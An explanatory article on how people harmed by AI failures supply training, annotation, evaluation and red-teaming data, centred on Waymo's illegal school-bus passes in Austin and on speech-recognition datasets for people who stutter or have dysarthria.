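# When people harmed by an AI system supply the data to fix it

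## What does it mean for affected people to supply the data for a fix?

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, collected data on school buses in Austin, Texas, after its cars had repeatedly driven past them while children were getting on or off. The Austin Independent School District, which runs the buses, had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had refused.

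When an AI system fails a group of people, its developer (the company or institution that builds the system and can change it) may ask that group for recordings, labels, test questions or access to whatever the system misreads. Such requests occur in speech recognition, machine translation and the moderation of online abuse. Sometimes the group starts collecting data before any developer asks. The affected group includes the people the system has harmed, endangered or served badly, and others who share their situation. A contributor is a person or organization that belongs to the group or speaks for it, and that supplies data, labels or tests.

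Developers ask affected people for data because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, its training data, and usually does worst on whatever the examples lacked. Shaomei Wu, who works on speech technology with people who stutter, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Workshop aims to create speech AI for all* (2025) that developers train and tune speech systems on typical speech, so the systems struggle with everyone else's. Instead of asking the people concerned, developers have also tried reusing datasets from other projects or generating artificial ones. *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people who stutter would like to govern their recordings, notes that reuse can go beyond what people consented to and that artificial disability data can reinforce stereotypes.

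### From failure to fix

People affected by a failure can first help by reporting what happened, with footage or a log if there is one. Developers also look for failures themselves. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025. But affected people may have better evidence. Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo's lawyers that the district had counted nineteen illegal passes between the start of the school year and 20 November.

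The next step is diagnosis, which determines whether anyone needs to collect data at all. Waymo traced the September fault to a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had already stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. More pictures of flashing lights would not have fixed that. An incident in January 2026 looked similar but happened differently, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". Better recognition might have made the query unnecessary, but the wrong answer came from a person. Contributors can help with diagnosis because they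 know the situation (when a driver puts the stop arm out, what a speaker does when a word won't come), though they depend on the developer to tell them what happened inside the system.

If the problem turns out to be missing examples, someone must collect and annotate them. Annotation means attaching labels or transcripts to examples so that they can be used to train or test a model. It requires judgement. Annotators must decide, for instance, whether the transcript of a stuttered sentence should keep the repeated syllables, and those who treat the repetitions as mistakes will produce a different dataset from those who treat them as speech. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), people who stutter helped write the annotation guidelines. It is one of several recent projects in which contributors set the rules for labelling as well as doing it.

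The developer then changes the system. It can retrain the model from the beginning, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specific dataset), or leave the training alone and change a rule. Waymo did roughly the last of these in November, when its update stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above staying put for the bus. Contributors are rarely involved in this step. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception in Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who work on machine translation for African languages. Speakers of the languages took part in everything from gathering text to building the models.

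Evaluation data are examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure how well the model works. A model tested on sentences from its training data may do well only because it has memorized them. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct one. If a caller says "please call my sister at nine tonight" and the software writes "please call call my sitter at tonight", one word is added, one is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. For Chinese, researchers commonly count characters instead of words. Contributors can supply the test examples, and they can also argue about what score is good enough, which is a separate and often more important question.

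The last step is to release the fix and monitor whether it works. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that a year later the regulator opened a review of whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Monitoring therefore leads back to the first step, noticing failures, and the people at the bus stop are again among those in a position to do so.

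### What contributors hand over

Contributions come in four kinds, and people tend to lump them together as "data".

Affected people can supply the data used to train a model. In *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, Li and Wu document how StammerTalk, a community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, recorded and curated its own speech to train speech recognition software.

Annotators interpret examples that may come from anywhere. Tattle, a civic-technology organisation in India that builds datasets to counter online abuse, paid contributors to label about 8,000 tweets as abusive or not. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) closely followed Tattle's work for eight months in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*.

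Evaluation data is used to measure a model and should not be used to train it. In 2024, for example, Tattle brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to help write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely when asked about hate and sex-related crimes.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and record its faults. For example, a woman who has received caste abuse in her messages might try different prompts on a chatbot until it produces such abuse, then save her prompts.

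These categories overlap somewhat. Prompts that a red-teamer saves can become evaluation data if someone keeps them as a fixed test, and evaluation data becomes training data once the developer trains on it, which makes it much less useful as a test. The distinction matters to contributors because those who hand over only training data must take the developer's word that it helped, unless they keep a private test set they can run themselves.

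### Who speaks for the people harmed

In Austin, the person most directly at risk was a child crossing the road. The school district's letter describes a Waymo car passing a bus while a student who had just walked in front of it was still in the road. Every other child who rides the buses ran the same risk. The district, rather than any of these children, wrote the letter and dealt with Waymo, and it is a public authority with a legal department.

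There are good reasons for an organisation to act on behalf of the people affected. A child can't negotiate with a company. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) quotes a researcher who said that children in a public-sector project had no agency "because by law they're not capable of making decisions". An organisation can also do things that no single parent can, such as adding up incidents across a whole city. But it has its own interests, including its legal position and its working relationship with the company, and it can settle for less than the people it represents would.

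Some of Tattle's contributors had experienced abuse themselves, while others worked closely with victims and survivors. Both groups know a great deal, but they know different things. Tattle had chosen to work on online abuse, and the contributors had not necessarily chosen that problem themselves. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one of them asked Tattle's research lead why online abuse was even a problem worth solving.

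In weaker cases, other people merely stand in for the affected group. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers played children and actors played patients, and one interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company who "can sometimes represent the group". They object that members of any group differ in their views, and that those who are easy to recruit tend not to be the worst off. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, make a similar point about Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers that would be an obvious partner for collecting queer people's speech. Its members come mostly from the Global North and mostly speak English. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues recommend that a project state openly whom it leaves out.

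Advocates who are happy to make their data public are a poor guide to what less outspoken people would accept, and stuttering is perhaps the clearest example. Many contributors to one public collection of stuttered voices let the organisers use their real names. But when Li and colleagues surveyed 149 people who stutter in China and the United States, more than half in each country said they often or always avoid speaking situations because of their stutter.

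### How much control a contributor has

The classic model of participation is a ladder that Sherry Arnstein drew in 1969 for citizens dealing with city governments. She objected that officials could invite people to take part, claim to have heard everyone, and keep all the power. Delgado and colleagues use a four-level scale for AI projects, in which affected people may be consulted, included, treated as collaborators or put in charge. For data, it helps to start at a level below consultation.

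In the least participatory case, the developer takes the data without asking. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* notes that speech models such as OpenAI's Whisper were trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, likely gathered without the speakers' consent. Birhane and colleagues would not count this as participation, because participants have to know they are participating.

People also give data because someone asked. They can say yes or no, usually once, and may hear nothing afterward. One of the advocates Li and colleagues interviewed had recorded his voice for a speech study and never learned what came of it.

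When developers pay contributors, they recognise that the work takes effort and skill, but pay alone gives contributors no say in what the developers build. More than 49,000 online workers helped sort the pictures in ImageNet, the dataset used to develop much of modern computer vision, but the researchers decided what the work was for.

Contributors who help design a fix can change the fix itself. While compiling a list of slurs, Tattle's contributors pointed out that some also demean sex work as an occupation, and proposed "profession" as a new category of abuse.

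Ownership is at the top of the scale. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language. They then kept the recordings from outside companies, on the grounds that any technology built from the recordings should be built by Māori and benefit Māori first. When many contributors own a dataset, they usually need a data steward, a body that holds the dataset for them and decides who may use it and for what.

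Real projects can span more than one rung. Tattle's contributors earned money and reshaped the categories, but most thought Tattle should decide how to deal with the platforms. StammerTalk is among the most community-led of these projects, but Sheppard and colleagues note that a core team designed the project without the speakers.

Most projects give participants little influence. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described their own work as participatory. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of them. Eight let participants influence the system's scope and purpose, and three kept community members involved from start to finish. None let participants decide against using AI, though a search for AI papers would probably have missed projects that dropped it. Critics call the worst cases "participation-washing", which means presenting unpaid, superficial or powerless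 involvement as real participation. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, at least when a token exercise displaces a serious one.

### Take part, refuse, or set terms

When a developer asks an affected group for data, one answer is to take part, because exclusion causes the harm. If a speech recogniser fails people who stutter because it was trained on too little stuttered speech, withholding that speech prolongs the failure for other people who stutter. A Tattle contributor called the arrangement unfair but argued that the platforms would have acted by now if they were going to do it unprompted, so "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option".

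The opposite answer is that affected people should refuse, because the developer owes the repair. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues supply much of the argument, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Walker's account of reparations, in which whoever did the wrong is obliged to acknowledge it and make amends. A better dataset may prevent some future harm, but it does nothing about the harm already done, and it leaves the injured party doing the work. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues want the people harmed to be able to hold the companies to account, though they stop short of telling anyone to refuse. Refusal can also be tactical, because a group has leverage when it can give or withhold something the developer needs, and data is hard to withhold once it has been handed over. Refusing a company doesn't have to mean refusing the technology, as the Māori recordings show.

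A middle option is to take part only on conditions that someone can enforce. Li and colleagues asked their survey respondents about four: screening of anyone who wants to use the data, regular updates on its use, an open channel for questions, and an easy way to delete one's own recordings. Each averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for importance. A high rating doesn't necessarily mean that people would refuse to take part without the condition, and a condition protects contributors only to the extent that they can hold the developer to it. The organiser of one collection of stuttered voices had little time and no lawyer, so he took most of the release form from ChatGPT. He noticed only later that a technology company might also want the recordings, and that the form allowed uses he hadn't considered.

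## What happened when a school district helped Waymo?

Austin ISD could document what Waymo's cars were doing because it was already filming vehicles that passed its buses. The district put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The footage goes to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard doubtful cases. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo LLC.

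### The update and the refusal

The nineteen passes the district counted happened between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one case, the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

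In another city, Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. A news report of the incident led NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

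That same month, Waymo's engineers found the fault that made stopped cars drive on past a bus to get out of its way. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo gradually released the fix between 5 and 17 November, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November, the first day of the rollout, that updates were in place.

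The district's lawyers answered on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They wrote that Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week and that five violations had come after the reassuring letter. They demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and they wanted an answer the same day.

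Some or all of the cars in those five passes may have been using the old software, because the cameras had filmed all five by 14 November, three days before the rollout finished. That makes the passes weaker evidence against the update, but they do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. The first clear evidence against the finished update came on 1 December, when another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children.

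Waymo refused to stop running. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) reports that Waymo didn't give its reasons when Reuters asked for them. NHTSA's Topka (2025) had also asked, in a 24 November email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop running at those hours and whether it would file a recall, but she did not order it to do either.

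Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on the 10th. It owned all 3,067 of the recalled cars and had already updated them, so none had to go back to a workshop. The recall put a three-week-old fix on the official record and did not change how the cars drove. Waymo said it believed the fix had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

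Published counts of the Austin violations vary, mostly because they come from different dates. The district had counted 19 by 20 November, and in early December it told CBS News there had been 20 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). It later listed four more for FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Education Week (2026) gave 23 when a second federal inquiry opened on 23 January, a figure that appears to predate the 12 January violation.

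### Half a day in a car park

The district helped Waymo even though it hadn't got the pause it asked for. Its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that in early December he offered Waymo the district's buses and a car park for testing, though reports differ on whose idea the session was.

The session took place in mid-December and lasted about four hours. Waymo brought two cars. Hafezizadeh supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, or at least seven according to public records, to represent a fleet of more than 550. The variety matters because a system that recognizes one make of bus well may do worse on another whose lamps look different. Waymo's cars viewed the buses' lights from varying distances, both the amber ones, which warn that a bus is about to stop, and the red ones, which require drivers to stop and stay stopped. Hafezizadeh said his staff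 did everything Waymo's people asked.

In January Waymo described the session to FOX 7 Austin as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was still reviewing what it had learned. It didn't say whether the recordings were for training the software or for testing it.

### The passes that followed

"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. The violation on 12 January is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and near misses, has published a preliminary account of it.

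The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way, with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as the law required. Three cars then illegally overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question about the bus's signals to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, and a fourth car passed illegally before the answer came. The assistant gave the wrong answer, the Waymo car drove on, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hit.

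Two days later the district recorded another pass, of a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating both passes and the other Austin incidents, and later added a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

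NHTSA can press for a recall. On 6 November 2026, it replaced its first investigation with the review of the update, which it calls a recall query. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA also wants to know what caused the incidents after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA had reached no finding by mid-November.

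NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of came after the update, but in Austin nineteen passes came before 17 November and about seven are publicly known from the months after. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that the public doesn't, or it left out many of the district's early ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency marked its totals confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. Even if most incidents did come after the update, that doesn't necessarily mean the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix and the period since has been much longer.

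The district's numbers are weak evidence of whether the update helped. The district recorded five passes in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January, well below the old rate of 1.5 a week. But Thanksgiving and Christmas probably took up about three of those weeks. At the old rate, five school weeks would produce seven or eight passes on average, and five or fewer almost a quarter of the time.

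Waymo's claim about the period since March is stronger, if it is true. About twenty school weeks, excluding the summer holidays, passed between the 25 March incident and early November. The old rate would have produced around thirty violations, and going from thirty to zero is too large a drop to put down to luck. But the claim comes from Waymo and is about citations, which a car is unlikely to get if it passes a bus without a camera. Koopman notes that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses have automatic cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on someone seeing the violation.

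### Why the car-park data may not have helped

The simplest explanation for the passes just after the session is that Waymo hadn't used the data yet. Even the November update, which needed no new recordings, took eighteen days to reach every car after the decision to release it. To use new recordings, Waymo has to annotate them, train on them and test the result before updating its cars. The pass on 19 December came within days of the session, and in mid-January Waymo was still reviewing the results. Those passes are therefore almost no evidence of whether the data was any good. Delay is a weaker explanation for the pass on 25 March, because Waymo had by then had the recordings for about three months.

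A second possibility is that a car park is too different from a road. Parked buses at measured distances can teach a system what the lights look like, but they are less useful for teaching it what makes a real stop confusing, such as traffic streaming past the bus or a stop arm that swings out as the car arrives. The Oltorf Street scene had several moving cars, four of which were setting the wrong example.

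Better data on lights also wouldn't have helped with the fault Waymo diagnosed in the autumn, which was in what a car did after it had stopped. That diagnosis fits Hafezizadeh's description of the cars as treating a school bus like a stop sign, though some didn't stop at all. A car that stops and then drives off has usually detected something. The recordings might still have helped with the cars that never stopped.

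The rule is also unusual. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops, looks and goes. At a school bus, the driver has to stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back, however clear the road is. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that a stop sign on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. He would expect rare situations like this to cause trouble for a system that uses end-to-end machine learning, where one trained model goes from sensor readings to driving decisions with few hand-written rules in between. He doesn't claim that this is what went wrong at Waymo. If it is, half a day of flashing lights would not help much, because the system would need examples of the whole encounter, including the waiting.

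The November update also seems to have fixed only one of several causes of the problem. Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour it fixed appeared only with a release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September. Yet the district has videos of passes from the first week of school, and Atlanta's schools told Education Week that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The release can hardly explain the earliest of these. Waymo also tied only twelve citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, while the district had filmed nineteen passes by mid-November. Some of the other seven may have involved the same fault, even though Waymo had not tied citations for them to it.

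Human error is one of those causes, and recordings of buses would not fix it. The assistant in Michigan could have been badly trained, hurried, or looking at a poor picture. The NTSB has not yet said which, if any. On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the pass, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain in detail what remote assistants do around stopped buses and how they or the software decide that a car may go. A better remedy than recordings might be a rule that no assistant can clear a car to pass a bus on the basis of one yes-or-no question.

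The data may still have been useful, but the public record can't show what it changed, if anything. To show this, Waymo would have to run the software with and without the Austin recordings on the same bus encounters and publish the results. NHTSA may know more, because in December it asked Waymo about every test the company had run or planned on the problem and every change it expected to make in the following 120 days.

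### Is the software a worse driver than people are?

Pickford conceded to FOX 7 Austin that 24 violations were few compared with the more than 7,000 that the district had issued to all drivers, but he was troubled that Waymo kept receiving them. He said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

This compares a person with a fleet. One piece of software drives every Waymo car, so every violation goes on the same record. A motorist who drives 250 miles a week would need more than 150 years to cover the two million miles that Waymo's cars covered each week in October 2025. Only some of those miles were in Austin, but the comparison is still uneven. If a hundred taxis in the city each had their own human driver, and those drivers collected 24 citations between them, most would have one or none, and the district would count nearly all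 of them among its 98%.

The 98% doesn't prove that people learn from a citation, either. Someone who illegally passes a bus once every two years will rarely get caught twice in one semester, whether or not the first fine changed their driving. Hafezizadeh's evidence looks better, but it may compare full years with a partial one. He said that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000, and he credited a drop in repeat offenders. Pickford's 7,000 seems to cover only the school year up to January, judging by his comparison with Waymo's 24. If Hafezizadeh was using the same figure, the yearly total may not have fallen at all.

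The district has a point, though not quite the one Pickford made, because a fleet with a single driver ought to be easier to correct than a city full of motorists. Waymo can change every car it owns in under two weeks, and no school district can change the behaviour of 7,000 people that quickly. Violations that continue after such a change are evidence against the fix, which one motorist's second offence could not be.

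A fair comparison would measure how often Waymo's cars illegally passed the stopped buses they encountered, before and after the update, and how often human drivers did so on the same streets. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped bus. Without that count, it's hard to judge between Waymo, which believes its cars do better than people, and Koopman, whose rough estimate is that they do perhaps ten times worse. Even with it, someone would have to decide how many encounters without an illegal pass are enough to call the problem fixed.

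Koopman thinks Waymo should not have been free to keep driving in the meantime. He suggests a system like penalty points on a driver's licence, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to take its cars off the road or keep them out of situations they handle badly. He also notes that Waymo had milder options than the one it refused, such as putting human safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to keep them away from the buses, but as far as he knows it did neither.

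A reader of Koopman's article objected that self-driving cars may be much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, and that accepting this could be worthwhile if it saves lives. Waymo makes a similar argument when it says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The objection is weaker because the district asked Waymo to pause for about eight hours a day until the repair was done, not to leave Austin. Even so, a pause would have made children safer only if the cars replacing Waymo's were less likely to pass a bus, and five of the six vehicles that passed one on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's.

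## How much does data from the affected group reduce errors?

Nobody outside Waymo and its regulators can tell whether the Austin recordings made its cars safer. Speech recognition provides better evidence, because researchers have trained systems on recordings from people who stutter or have speech disabilities and published the error rates before and after. Some of those rates fell sharply. More data addresses only some of the reasons a system makes more errors for one group than for another, so knowing those reasons helps in judging the improvements.

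### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. If a developer trains the same kind of model a hundred times, each time on a fresh sample of examples, the main prediction for an input is the answer that most of those models give. The best possible prediction is the answer that would be wrong least often given the information in the input.

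Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. If someone with slurred speech pronounces "pat" and "bat" identically, a recogniser given only that word has to guess. Bias is the loss from the main prediction differing from the best possible one. It arises when a type of model can't fit the group however many examples it gets. A recogniser built on the assumption that no vowel lasts longer than half a second will keep getting prolonged vowels wrong. Variance is the loss from individual models differing from the main prediction because their training samples differ. A model trained on two people who stutter learns those two people's habits, and a different pair would have produced a different model.

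For a group $a$, the error is then

$$\text{error}_a = \text{noise}_a + \text{bias}_a + \text{variance}_a$$

and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part. (For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts negatively wherever the main prediction is wrong, because a model that strays from a wrong answer lands on the right one.) Chen and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no predictions and for squared errors. Word error rates are neither, so for speech the split is a guide to causes and not an exact account.

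More examples from the group mainly reduce variance, and a more flexible type of model reduces bias. Noise falls only with a new kind of information, such as the rest of the sentence or a video of the speaker's lips. Chen and colleagues showed that if two groups differ in noise, a model without such information can give them equal errors only by making some predictions worse than necessary. Dividing error into bias, variance and noise covers only the model's own predictions, so it leaves out failures like the wrong answer a Waymo car got from its remote assistant.

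### Diminishing returns and a floor

As a group's sample grows, its error usually falls quickly at first and then flattens out. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this that also counts the help a group gets from everybody else's data:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The coefficient $\sigma_g$ reflects how much the group's error depends on its own examples, and $\tau_g$ reflects how much it depends on the size of the whole pool. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast each part shrinks as the data grows. The floor $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data because of noise and any bias in the model.

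Suppose a speech recogniser has 10,000 hours of recordings from fluent speakers, and its word error rate for people who stutter, in percent, is $40/\sqrt{n_g} + 200/\sqrt{n} + 6$, where $n_g$ is the hours of recordings from people who stutter and $n$ is the total hours. The numbers are invented, but the formula has the same form as Rolf and colleagues'.

| Hours from people who stutter | Part that depends on their own hours | Part that depends on all hours | Floor | Word error rate |
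|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 48.0% |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 28.0% |
| 16 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 18.0% |
| 64 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.0% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.5% |
| 1,024 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.2% |

Increasing the amount of stuttered speech from one hour to four cuts the error by 20 percentage points. Going from 256 hours to 1,024 cuts it by only 1.3 points, and collecting those 768 extra hours would take more than 1,500 people if each recorded for half an hour. With 16 hours of stuttered speech, adding 10,000 hours from fluent speakers would cut the error by about 0.6 points, while adding 48 hours from people who stutter would cut it by 5. No quantity of recordings takes the error below 6%. If the error for fluent speakers is already 4%, closing the gap requires changing the model or giving it another kind of information.

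Real datasets vary widely in how closely they resemble this example. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five of them. In one image dataset, performance on animals depended almost entirely on the number of animal pictures, and each doubling of that number removed about 28% of the error that more data could remove. In a dataset of book reviews, where the task was to predict a reader's star rating from the text, the total number of reviews mattered much more. Doubling the number of history reviews cut the part of the error that depended on that number by only 5%, and that part was already small.

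Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the fitted numbers literally, because quite different values can fit the same data. They also used the formula to plan a collection of book reviews. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews, then calculated what share of the next 40,000 should come from one of the two genres. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%. On average, the plans still did better for the worse-served genre than an equal split did. But with estimates this variable, a developer who tells a community exactly how many hours of data it needs is probably guessing.

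Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether fine-tuning on more data from a group improves a model's performance on that group, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin and online comments. They kept the number of fine-tuning examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included their images, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the data included none from that source. They too found power-law formulas unstable, and fitted straight lines instead.

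More surprisingly, Alloula and colleagues found that neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial results predicted a large gain from more examples. They argue that the gain depends on how far apart the pre-trained model places the groups in its internal representation of the data. If it represents two groups in much the same way, examples from either group will work for both. They prove this only for fine-tuning that changes just the model's last layer, though their experiments also support it. A developer could measure this separation before asking anyone for recordings. Severely slurred or stuttered speech sounds so unlike most training data that a large gain seems likely, but that is a guess until someone fine-tunes a model and tests it.

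### Forty-nine hours of stuttered Mandarin

StammerTalk's recordings became a public dataset called AS-70. Between January and October 2023, two members who stutter interviewed 70 other adults who stutter over video calls (Gong, Xue and colleagues, *AS-70*, 2024). In sessions of up to an hour, each participant had a conversation with an interviewer, then read out 200 commands for a car or a smart home. Participants spoke for 33 minutes on average, divided fairly evenly between the two tasks, and the dataset totals 48.8 hours, including the interviewers' speech. The organisers encouraged participants to stutter on purpose while reading, so the recorded commands may contain more stuttering than commands in everyday use.

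Fifteen annotators and five checkers transcribed the speech verbatim. They marked repeated words or phrases, repeated sounds, prolonged sounds, fillers such as "um" that came from stuttering, and blocks, in which the speaker gets stuck. One of the checkers, the only one of the twenty who stutters, trained the others and did the final check of every session. The work took about three times as long as annotating fluent speech.

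Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned three recognisers on part of the data and tested them on speakers who were not in that part. They graded severity by the ratio of stuttering events to other characters in the transcript. Up to 7% counted as mild (45 people), up to 12% as moderate (16) and anything above that as severe (9). The table gives character error rates for OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 and for a Conformer, a type of recogniser, already trained on a large collection of Mandarin speech.

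| Test recordings | Whisper before | Whisper after | Conformer before | Conformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild stuttering | 14.50% | 5.18% | 11.41% | 5.20% |
| Moderate stuttering | 28.50% | 13.46% | 17.81% | 8.00% |
| Severe stuttering | 95.33% | 18.92% | 33.21% | 9.25% |
| Conversation | 17.83% | 10.19% | 11.82% | 7.96% |
| Commands | 46.85% | 5.74% | 20.40% | 3.32% |
| All | 27.20% | 8.75% | 15.00% | 6.24% |

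The fall from 95% to 19% for severe stuttering is the most striking result here, but also one of the least reliable. Gong and colleagues split the nine speakers with severe stuttering across the training, development and test sets, so the test set has at most seven of them, and one unusual voice could shift the result a lot. The Conformer got only a third of the characters wrong on the same recordings, so the speech was far from unintelligible. Whisper tended to output far too many repetitions for these speakers, which raised its error rate, and much of its improvement may come from producing fewer of them.

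The scoring also favoured the fine-tuned models, because Gong and colleagues removed the stuttered characters from the correct transcripts before comparing. A recogniser that wrote down every repeated syllable would therefore score worse, and the models probably learned from AS-70 partly to leave the repetitions out. That helps someone giving voice commands to a car but is less useful to someone who wants a verbatim transcript.

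The most serious flaw in the study by Gong and colleagues is that the test contained the same command sentences as the training data, in different voices. Participants took their commands from shared lists, with a new list for every 25 people. Whisper's errors fell by 88% on commands but only 43% on conversation, and Gong and colleagues say the shared sentences may be why the fine-tuned models did so well on commands. Whisper also started out much worse on commands, so its errors there had further to fall. But that can't explain why they ended up well below its errors on conversation, and the same thing happened with the other two recognisers. Learning the list is fine for a product that accepts only a fixed list of commands, but the conversation figures are a better guide for dictating a letter.

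### The Speech Accessibility Project

The largest effort of this kind is the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced in 2022 with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It records adults who have Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which progressively weakens the muscles), or who have had a stroke. Many of them have dysarthria, which is slurred, strained or poorly coordinated speech caused by poor muscle control. Participants read out commands and passages from novels, and answer open questions such as how to make breakfast for four. Before the project began, the largest database of such speech contained recordings of 16 people with cerebral palsy.

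In its first published study, the project trained a recogniser on 151 hours of speech from 190 people with Parkinson's and tested it on other people with the disease. The word error rate was 23.69%, or nearly one word in four, against 36.3% for a system trained on people without Parkinson's. The project describes this as an improvement of roughly 30%, though its figures work out at 35%. Errors fell for almost everyone in the test, including people whose speech was unusual even for Parkinson's.

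A public competition followed in 2025, using more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with a range of conditions. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for Whisper large-v2, a free model that hadn't been trained on the recordings. Only 12 of the 22 teams beat Whisper's word error rate, even though all of them had access to the recordings.

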